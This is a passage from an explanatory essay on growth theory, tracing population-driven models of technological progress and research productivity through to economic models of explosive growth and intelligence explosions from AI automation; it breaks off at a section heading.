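The feedback can also produce acceleration without a singularity. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee that uses different formulas for the same two influences. In it, growth can speed up forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

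Kremer's theory applies to the world, or to any region whose people share ideas, but not to single countries. Belgium has fewer people than the Democratic Republic of the Congo but is far richer, because Belgians have the education and institutions to use inventions from around the world.

China and India raise a harder problem, since both had huge populations but produced little research when Kremer was writing. Kremer allows that poor people may be less likely to invent things. Extra people could then reduce invention by making everyone poorer, but with s at one third this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. And in the theory, population grows because technology has already improved, so income stays the same. Kremer attributes the remaining differences between countries to institutions, and assumes that these differences average out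 over very long periods.

Kremer also considered a theory in which population has no effect and technology speeds up by itself because each invention makes the next one easier. To match the historical figures, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by about eight. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War with no such jump, so he rejected the theory. It could be true only if inventions had made further inventions easier to a far greater degree in the past than they do now.

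### Five regions that the sea separated

Kremer's regression of population growth on population can't establish what caused what, because many things rose together. He therefore looked for places with separate histories. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice sheets raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. There was almost no contact between these regions until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology and the densest population.

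The table shows Kremer's figures. For the last column, he chose the rate of invention that gives the right density for Eurasia and Africa, then used it to calculate the other densities.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
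| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but they lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had stopped making the bone tools their ancestors used. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer took much of this from Jared Diamond's *Discover* article "Ten Thousand Years of Solitude", which calls Tasmania's isolation the longest in human history.

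If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The test has an advantage over a curve fitted to world totals because it compares places at the same date, and a general upward trend can't explain why some regions advanced further than others.

But there are only five data points, and the odds assume that every order was equally likely. Large regions also have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The people of Flinders Island may simply have been too few to survive a run of bad years. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would not fit the pattern, though Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert.

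The model also fits the actual numbers poorly. It predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas, and it requires a rate of invention about six times the one in Kremer's regression. Kremer could raise the American figure to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region. But with so few regions, adjustments that improve the fit are easy to find. The test is modest evidence that larger connected populations made faster progress before 1500, but it provides little evidence of how much faster.

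### How falling birth rates broke the link

In the simplest version of the theory, population grows as fast as technology allows, but real populations can't always keep up. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and s is one third, population would have to grow by 3 per cent a year to hold income down. World population has never grown that fast, even when its growth rate peaked in the 1960s. So once technology improves quickly enough, income per person starts to rise.

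In Kremer's fuller version, rising income eventually reduces the number of children people have. The possible reasons he mentions include higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children, especially as women's pay rises, and more education, which also tends to reduce family size. Population growth therefore first rises with income, then peaks and falls, as it did in the demographic transition. Unlike von Foerster's equation, this version allows for a slowdown caused by prosperity.

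World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to the United Nations. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay stable in the long run. In richer countries the decline began around 1880. That timing fits the record of income per person in the leading economies better than the record of world output, whose growth peaked between 1950 and 1973.

Fewer births explain why extra output stopped producing extra people, but not why growth was steady. World population still rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 7.7 billion in 2019. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple equation, it should have more than quadrupled. Growth in the United States did not rise nearly that much. Kremer knew about this problem and discussed a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones in which improvements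 can become harder to find.

### The idea production function

Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function. One common form, leaving out a constant, is

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises progress by only 41 per cent, perhaps because many work on the same problems.

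The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to improve technology by a given percentage as technology advances. If β is 0, it never gets harder, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also falls.

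For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. A quantity raised to a power grows at its own rate multiplied by that power. For example, if E grows by 4 per cent a year, its square grows by about 8 per cent. Steady growth therefore requires

λ × growth of E = β × growth of A

and dividing by β gives

growth of A = λ × growth of E ÷ β

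*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated β at about 3.1 for the United States as a whole, taking λ as 1. American research effort has grown by about 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. The formula then gives technological progress of 4.3 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.4 per cent a year.

If the number of researchers in this example suddenly doubled and then went on growing by 4.3 per cent a year, technology would at first improve twice as fast, by 2.8 per cent a year. But faster progress would mean that further progress became harder sooner. Half of the boost to growth would be gone after about nine years, and technology would end up only 25 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

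If the number of researchers stopped growing instead, technology would keep improving, but ever more slowly. The rate of progress would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent a year within 23 years, and to about 0.3 per cent within a century.

Theories in which β is above zero are called semi-endogenous. In them, growth comes from research, but research effort has to keep growing to sustain it. The share of people who do research can't rise above 100 per cent, so in the very long run research effort can grow only as fast as population. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) concludes that in this kind of model population growth is ultimately the only source of lasting growth in income per person.

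### The evidence that research has become less productive

The estimate of β depends on how one measures research. The working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the results of research by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. It measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the pay of college-educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

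By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Growth per researcher, which they call research productivity, therefore fell by a factor of 41. At that pace it halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate. (The working paper's estimate of β was slightly higher, at 3.4.)

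Some economists had argued that totals like these could mislead. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, and the extra researchers might be spread across them. Research on each product could then be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues checked this by looking at particular technologies.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, β for chips is only 0.2, because research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year while chip density grew by 35 per cent a year (7 ÷ 35 = 0.2). Research productivity fell quickly because the industry made so much progress, though each 1 per cent improvement made the next only slightly harder. For corn and soybeans, estimates of β range from about 4 to 7.

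There were some exceptions to the fall in research productivity. Cotton research became slightly more productive by one measure, and some cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, before a long decline. But research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of the American listed companies sampled.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why anyone should expect a given amount of research to raise productivity by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But measuring gains in percentages explains only part of the decline in research productivity. American productivity roughly tripled over the period, so the same percentage gain was about three times as large in absolute terms by the end. Measured in absolute gains, research productivity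 still fell by a factor of about 14.

It is less certain that ideas have become harder to find. Official figures miss a lot of inventive work, such as starting new kinds of businesses. If this uncounted work has grown more slowly than formal research, the true β is lower. Companies may also have moved towards research that protects their market position but adds little to productivity. Research spending would then produce less growth even if good ideas were as easy to find as before.

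### Can the same theory explain both periods?

A natural test is to combine the Malthusian part of Kremer's theory with a modern estimate of β. If everyone is a potential inventor, research effort is proportional to population, so technology grows at a rate proportional to P^λ ÷ A^β. Malthusian population growth keeps A in proportion to P^s. Putting the two together gives a growth rate proportional to P^(λ − sβ), so the scale effect is

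B = λ − s × β

If s is one third, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, B is slightly below zero. Growth would then not have accelerated, because new ideas would have become harder to find about as fast as population grew.

Kremer's own estimates give a very different answer. He assumed that technology had recently grown by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, and that B had been 1 for most of history. These assumptions imply a λ of 1.2 and a β of only 0.6. His β is much lower because he measured research effort by the whole population, which has grown far more slowly than research spending. The table shows how much B depends on the measure of research effort and on the importance of land.

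| Importance of land (s) | B with Kremer's estimates (λ = 1.2, β = 0.6) | B with Bloom and colleagues' estimates (λ = 1, β = 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | −1.17 |

The value of 0.10 for s comes from Kremer, who suggested that land might matter this little once the model includes capital. If so, even the high modern β leaves B at 0.69, not far from Roodman's fitted value of 0.55. Roodman similarly argues that growth can accelerate while returns to research fall, because people, capital and technology all grow together. But if land mattered as much as the English records imply, the modern β can't have applied in the past. A β estimated from formal research since 1930 may be a poor guide to how farmers and craftsmen innovated in 1300.

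The modern evidence rules out a β of zero if research effort has grown as much as the figures imply, because growth would then have sped up enormously. It doesn't establish what caused the earlier acceleration, because the same research difficulties could have followed after 1930 whether population had driven technology or institutions and science had changed once.

Unified growth theory gives another explanation of the move from one period to the other. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil published a version in 2000 that Roodman considers perhaps the most comprehensive attempt to explain the Malthusian era, industrialisation and the demographic transition in one model. As in Kremer's theory, a growing population gradually speeds up technological progress. This makes education more valuable, because people need it to cope with new technology. Parents respond by having fewer children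 and educating them more, and better-educated people improve technology faster still. Population growth eventually slows, and the gains from technology go into higher incomes instead.

This theory can explain why growth continued when birth rates fell, since education partly replaced population size as a source of growth. It is hard to test against Kremer's theory because both predict that incomes and schooling rise as fertility falls. World totals can't show whether parents had smaller families because school mattered more, because their own time had become more valuable, or for some other reason. The choice between the theories matters less for the acceleration before 1800, when schooling was rare almost everywhere, because both explain that acceleration mainly by population.

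None of these theories makes steady growth an obvious outcome. According to Roodman, if people can increase every input by reinvesting output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away, and steady growth would require an exact balance. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily by itself.

Jones thinks this assumption is natural for population, because twice as many parents have about twice as many children. Nothing comparable makes ideas or machines multiply at a constant rate. But as Roodman points out, American income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate while population growth slowed sharply. Jones can answer that Americans use ideas from the whole world, and that research effort rose for reasons other than population. It would then be something of a coincidence that several changing influences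 added up to nearly the same total for a very long time.

### Why growth could slow

If Jones is right, the growth of recent decades depended mostly on changes that must eventually end. Jones divides American growth per person since the 1950s, about 2 per cent a year, roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
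| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but people can't spend ever more of their lives in school, and the increase has levelled off. "Better use of talent" includes the gains from less discrimination against women and Black Americans, which end once everyone is in the most suitable job. Only population growth can continue without limit. By itself it would raise income by 0.3 per cent a year, so income would take about 230 years to double instead of 35.

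Jones describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The split between a rising share of researchers and a rising population depends on an assumed value of one third for the effect of research effort on income. The figure for better use of talent is a rough guess. Different assumptions would change the final rate, but growth would still slow in any semi-endogenous model if research effort grew more slowly.

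That may take a long time. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research full time, so the share could keep rising for 50 or 100 years. But its growth has already slowed in rich countries. In the United States, the number of researchers grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 per cent from 2003 to 2018. Adding China and Russia to the rich countries' total nearly removes the slowdown, though it is unclear how much of China's research was new rather than catching up with others.

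Population may also start to shrink. In 2015–20, women averaged 1.7 births in China and in rich countries as a group, well below the 2.1 that keeps population stable. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a constant rate, technology approaches a ceiling. With β at 3.1, technology initially growing by 1.4 per cent a year, and the number of researchers falling by 0.5 per cent a year, technology would only about double before it stopped improving. Living standards would then stagnate while the population shrank. There is a ceiling even if β is zero, though it is much higher. Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible for similar reasons.

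Jones also gives reasons why growth might hold up. As China, India and other countries get richer, the number of researchers could become three to seven times as large. If half of the resulting gain came within a century, it could raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Women made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016, and by one estimate, removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century. Both gains would end once the missing researchers had joined. If machines could do research, however, research effort could keep growing even as the population fell.

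## What growth theory predicts if machines can replace labour

A falling population limits growth only as long as production and research need people. If AI systems and robots could do the same work, a firm could expand its workforce by buying more of them, as it now buys other machines. More output could then lead to more labour again, as it did before birth rates fell. But a factory can build a machine in far less than the roughly twenty years it takes a person to grow up.

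### Workers that a factory can build

Suppose that

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 per cent, because 2^0.4 is 1.32, so investment brings diminishing returns.

Suppose that AI can do everything human workers do, so that L includes AI workers as well as people. A million AI workers would make little difference to a workforce of billions. But once most workers are AI systems, investors can double K and L together, which doubles output, and can keep doing so without the return on investment falling. If research also raises A by 10 per cent while K and L double, output rises to 2.2 times its earlier level. These increasing returns tend to make growth accelerate.

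The rising difficulty of research could in principle cancel this out. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group, work out when it would in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In their model, growth accelerates if

(sum of the exponents on accumulable inputs) + λ ÷ β > 1

The ratio λ ÷ β comes from the idea production function and measures how much extra research effort raises technology in the long run. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put it at about 0.32. Today only capital is accumulable, so the total is 0.4 + 0.32, or 0.72, even if output could buy unlimited research. With AI workers, the total is 1 + 0.32, or 1.32. It would stay above 1 even if scarce land or another fixed input cut the sum of the exponents from 1 to 0.7.

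### How fast machines could multiply

Growth can be very fast even without increasing returns. Imagine machines that run and build one another without human help, and that produce output worth their own cost every year. If their owners reinvest 40 per cent of the output and 10 per cent of the machines wear out, 100 machines become 130 after a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature that they revised in 2025, write this as an equation:

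growth rate = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output reinvested, A is the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. In the example, growth is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1, or 30 per cent a year, with no new technology. If better technology raises A by 2 per cent a year, growth reaches 39 per cent after ten years and 49 per cent after twenty.

The predicted growth rate depends heavily on A, the yearly output per dollar of capital. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produces about $29 trillion a year, which is only about 40 cents per dollar of capital, even with people to run the machines. At 40 cents, the equation gives growth of 6 per cent. For growth to reach 30 per cent, the machines that replace workers would have to be cheap relative to the value of the work they do.

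Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, at 2023 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker, if the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output, as rich countries normally do, would grow by 30 per cent a year if no machines wore out. If 30 per cent of them wore out each year, the economy would have to reinvest two-fifths of its output to grow at the same rate. Some East Asian countries have reinvested that much.

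The estimate of how many operations the brain performs is very uncertain. If the true number is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same formula gives growth of only 6 per cent. If chip prices kept falling at the recent pace, they would offset that tenfold difference in about eight years. The calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain.

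### Davidson's probabilities

In Hanson's 2001 model, replacing workers with computers raised growth from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. But most of the current debate starts from Davidson's 2021 report. Davidson took existing growth models and added imaginary "AI robots" that could do any human job more cheaply than a person. Most of the models then predicted explosive growth.

In the main text, Davidson gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10 per cent. This combines a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. These are minimum figures, and an appendix gives best guesses:

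| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that can do any remote job arrives by 2080 | about 45% |
| AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth | about 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | about 75% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | about 30% |

Multiplying the first three gives 27 per cent, and a small allowance for other causes, such as computer emulations of human brains, brings the total close to 30. Davidson chose 2080 because even AI robots might need a couple of decades to become numerous enough. The 30 per cent already includes the chance that advanced AI arrives too late, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as conditional on such AI. If advanced AI arrives in time, Davidson's figure is about 60 per cent.

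Davidson did not consider these numbers robust and wrote that "on a different day" the 30 per cent might have been 15 or 60. He thought the most likely outcome, at about 40 per cent, was that growth in income per person would fall below 1.5 per cent a year.

### Automating production and automating research

Machines might take over the production of goods before they take over research, or the other way round. Trammell and Korinek find that the two would have very different effects.

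If machines can produce goods, including more machines, growth rises sharply even if people still do all the research. Workers' share of total income falls towards zero, though wages could rise or fall. This shift would probably happen eventually even if robots never got cheaper, because improving technology would raise wages until a robot cost less than the worker it replaced.

If machines replace people only in research, people still limit how much the economy can produce. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. With λ ÷ β at one third, the difficulty grows faster than the research effort, and growth fades unless the population grows. Each percentage point of population growth then adds half a point to long-run technological progress, compared with a third of a point without automation.

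There would still be a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. These virtual researchers might soon work out how to automate production too. Returns to research also seem to be much higher for chips and AI software than for the economy as a whole, so AI that improves AI could behave differently.

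Once machines do both kinds of work, growth is hyperbolic in most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review. Some theories still predict steadier growth. Research may depend on experiments that must be run one after another, so adding researchers eventually stops helping. Companies may also invest less in inventions if rivals can make each one obsolete within months.

A newer model, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), produces runaway growth through a different mechanism. Economic activity produces data, which allow AI to take over more tasks. Data alone or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time. Unlike many earlier models, this one does not assume that machines are good substitutes for workers from the start. They become better substitutes as data accumulate.

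### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth: increasing returns once labour can be accumulated, the speed at which a digital workforce could expand, and the large jump in output that rapid automation would cause. They then assess nine counterarguments, judging how likely the obstacle in each is to prevent such growth.

| Counterargument | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
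|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | Unlikely |
| AI will be too hard to control for firms to rely on it | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
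| Physics limits production | Very unlikely |

Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all work, because several small risks can add up to a large one. If each of nine independent objections had a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that all of them were wrong would be only 39 per cent. They think the objections are related, which makes the combined risk smaller. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably help with several bottlenecks at once.

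The paper is less clear about what the even odds refer to. Its introduction applies them to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening by 2100, while its conclusion applies them to explosive growth alone, assuming the automation happens. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, puts the odds at "slightly better than even". The introduction and the conclusion can both be right only if widespread automation is almost certain by 2100.

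### Regulation

Governments could limit the largest training runs, which are hard to hide because they need so much computing power. They could also require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or use copyright law to restrict training data.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and AI keeps getting cheaper to train. They compare AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict a technology at home, which England wasn't trying to do.

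Davidson argues that a single permissive country would be enough. The arithmetic supports this if the country can grow fast enough. If a country with 1 per cent of world output doubled its economy every year while all the others grew by 3 per cent, world growth would reach 30 per cent within six years. But by then the country would account for more than a quarter of the world economy, and it would probably need to buy energy and materials from other countries.

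### Energy and land

Investment can produce more machines and AI workers, but it can't produce more land or sunlight. Trammell and Korinek show how much this matters with a model in which natural resources receive a fixed share of income. In the long run, output grows at

(growth rate of technology) ÷ (income share of inputs that investment can't increase)

Labour and natural resources together receive about two-thirds of income today, and nearly all of that goes to labour. With that share, if technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If machines replaced labour, only the share of natural resources would matter. That share is 5 per cent or less, so the same improvement in technology would produce growth of at least 20 per cent a year. The result is sensitive to this share, and if resources received 20 per cent of income, growth would be only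 5 per cent.

The share could well rise in an economy many times larger than today's. How soon depends on how far the use of energy and land can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold.

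Some resources would run short much sooner. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth but not stop it. Other minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without holding back the rest of the economy.

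### The time needed to build factories and robots

Even unlimited intelligent software can't make steel without a steelworks. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, tried to estimate how quickly an automated economy could build what it needs. US government tables show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it uses. Binder replaced the human workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, then calculated how fast the whole economy could expand if it put nearly all its output into copying itself.

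Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months, or grow by about 52 per cent a year. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of what the economy would have to build.

Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, which is growth of 19 per cent a year, and another two to double again, which is 41 per cent a year.

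Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a "rough research note". They argue that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robot factories would come next and could copy themselves about once a year with current technology. Both stages would lag behind progress in AI. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar say robot technology may take one to four years to do so.

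Binder answers the objection about construction time with data on steel, power and machine tools from tables of American production in 2017. However, the tables can't show whether robots will be able to do the work, which Binder assumes. They also measure physical quantities, which could grow faster than GWP. If machines made most goods very cheap, a tenfold increase in the quantity of goods would raise the value of output by much less than tenfold.

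### A preference for human services

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also want human teachers, therapists or priests, however capable the machines are. If so, these services could come to dominate spending as everything else gets cheaper, and their output could grow only as fast as the number of people providing them.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could still rise. If f is the share of work that people want other people to do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between different goods and services, then unlimited machine output in everything else raises total output by a factor of

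(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of work kept for humans | Rise in output if σ is 0.71 | Rise in output if σ is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold |

They consider a share of 5 to 10 per cent and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic. The large numbers depend on machines providing practically unlimited amounts of everything else. If machines made only ten times as much of each automated good, total output could rise at most tenfold. The formula also assumes that workers who lose their jobs can move into human services. Similar limits would apply if, for technical reasons, people still had to do some essential tasks.

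Davidson adds that preferences vary. A group that didn't mind being served by machines could grow faster than everyone else. And if spending on human services approached 100 per cent of income, the share left for everything else, including weapons, would shrink towards zero. Countries competing for power are unlikely to let that happen.

Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if GWP did not. That is a good reason to care about AI's effects, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about GWP.

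### No precedent for 30 per cent

No large economy has ever grown by 30 per cent a year. China averaged 9.5 per cent from 1979 to 2018, and it could copy technology that richer countries already had.

Davidson replies that the same reasoning could have led an economist in 1750 to wrongly rule out 3 per cent growth, because growth of world output had never been much above 0.3 per cent. Nothing in physics rules out growth as fast as 30 per cent either, since some bacteria can double every ten minutes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks 30 per cent is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect it. Growth also took more than 150 years to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent, and it would have to rise tenfold again in about half that time to reach 30 per cent by 2100.

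Davidson takes another version of the objection more seriously. Manufacturing grew quickly for decades before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output, so one might expect a similar early sign today. The economist William Nordhaus found few such signs in American data on productivity, wages and investment, and Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 do not change the result. Davidson thought the scarcity of early signs made explosive growth before 2040 less likely but had little bearing on the second half of the century. It is also weaker evidence against a sudden change, because if AI transforms the economy only once it can do nearly all of a job, little will show in the data beforehand.

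### Hammond's criticism of the method

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to greatly speed up growth for a time, but doubts that it could keep growth at 30 per cent. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Hammond argues that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu chose equations that produce explosive growth almost automatically.

The simplest of these equations makes output proportional to capital, so capital has an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, returns diminish and growth eventually stops without new technology. If it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Hammond sees no reason to trust a model so sensitive to one number.

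This is a strong objection to forecasts for the very long run, but it matters less for forecasts covering a few decades. With an exponent of 1, the number of machines grows by 30 per cent a year. With an exponent of 0.95, it still grows by 22 per cent a year once there are 100 times as many machines, but with an exponent of 0.8 it grows by only 6 per cent. Growth over those decades therefore depends largely on how far the exponent is below 1, which depends on how much land, energy and human work the economy still needs.

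Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business need not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't improve hamburgers. If so, growth might not keep accelerating. But the example of the self-copying machines and Binder's calculation both have only constant returns, so the argument doesn't rule out fast growth at a steady rate.

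Hammond also argues that somebody has to want the output. If owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Trammell and Korinek find that people would keep saving enough to sustain accelerating growth, though growth could slow if extra consumption became worth very little to people as they got richer. Hammond thinks extra consumption does lose its value in this way, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours in a day. But most of the world is far from that point. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

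Finally, Hammond thinks countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans, though their skills have not changed. Simply adding workers may therefore achieve less than the models predict. But the same evidence shows that extra workers can be very productive in a country with good institutions, and firms would presumably put AI workers there.

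### A one-time rise or lasting growth

Automation could make the world much richer without permanently changing how fast output grows. Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. A level effect can produce explosive growth for a while if it happens quickly. A 100-fold rise in output means average growth of 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, 26 per cent if it takes twenty and 10 per cent if it takes fifty. Growth then returns to whatever rate the remaining limits allow.

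Slow automation could therefore prevent explosive growth even if its total effect were very large. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years but grows only 12 per cent a year. They think automation would take 40 years at most, and the same rise over 35 years would require growth of 30 per cent a year.

Machines that build more machines could sustain fast growth for longer, but only until they ran out of land or energy. The table shows how long this would take if the use of both grew at the same rate as output. The last row uses Trammell and Korinek's figure for energy, which is less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

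| Limit | Room for growth | Years at 30% a year | Years if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All habitable land built up | 67-fold | 16 | 6 |
| Energy use equals sunlight (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 1,000-fold | 26 | 10 |
| Energy use equals sunlight (Trammell and Korinek) | 5,000-fold | 32 | 12 |

The practical limits are tighter, because people need farmland and would not want to cover the planet in factories and solar panels. But if output grows 30 per cent a year, halving the available room brings the limit forward by less than three years, and using resources ten times as efficiently postpones it by about nine. A fast phase on Earth could therefore last perhaps one to four decades, long enough for the economy to grow tens or thousands of times larger.

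Growth would probably slow before the economy reached these limits, as land and energy became more expensive and took a larger share of income. After that, output could grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to get more from the same resources. If they used up resources faster than nature replaced them, output could fall, as it did in Roodman's simulation.

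## Models in which AI research is itself automated

In the American economy, permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually improve technology by only about 25 per cent. Research on AI software seems to give a better return. If AI systems did that research, each improvement would let the same computers do more of it, and AI progress could accelerate even if the rest of the economy changed little. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

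### The condition for acceleration

Most models of this process start from the idea production function, which makes progress depend on research effort and on how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effort that goes into improving it. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If an improvement halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

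growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect (B) of λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1. It continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r. With an r of 0.32, as in the American economy, A improves by the 25 per cent given above. With an r of 1.39, software becomes 2.6 times as good and can run 2.6 times as many researchers, which is more than the initial doubling of research effort.

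The value of 1.39 comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Davidson, Korinek and Hammond. They estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times lower or higher. They get this figure by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) the chips can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens AI models used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

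### How researchers estimate r

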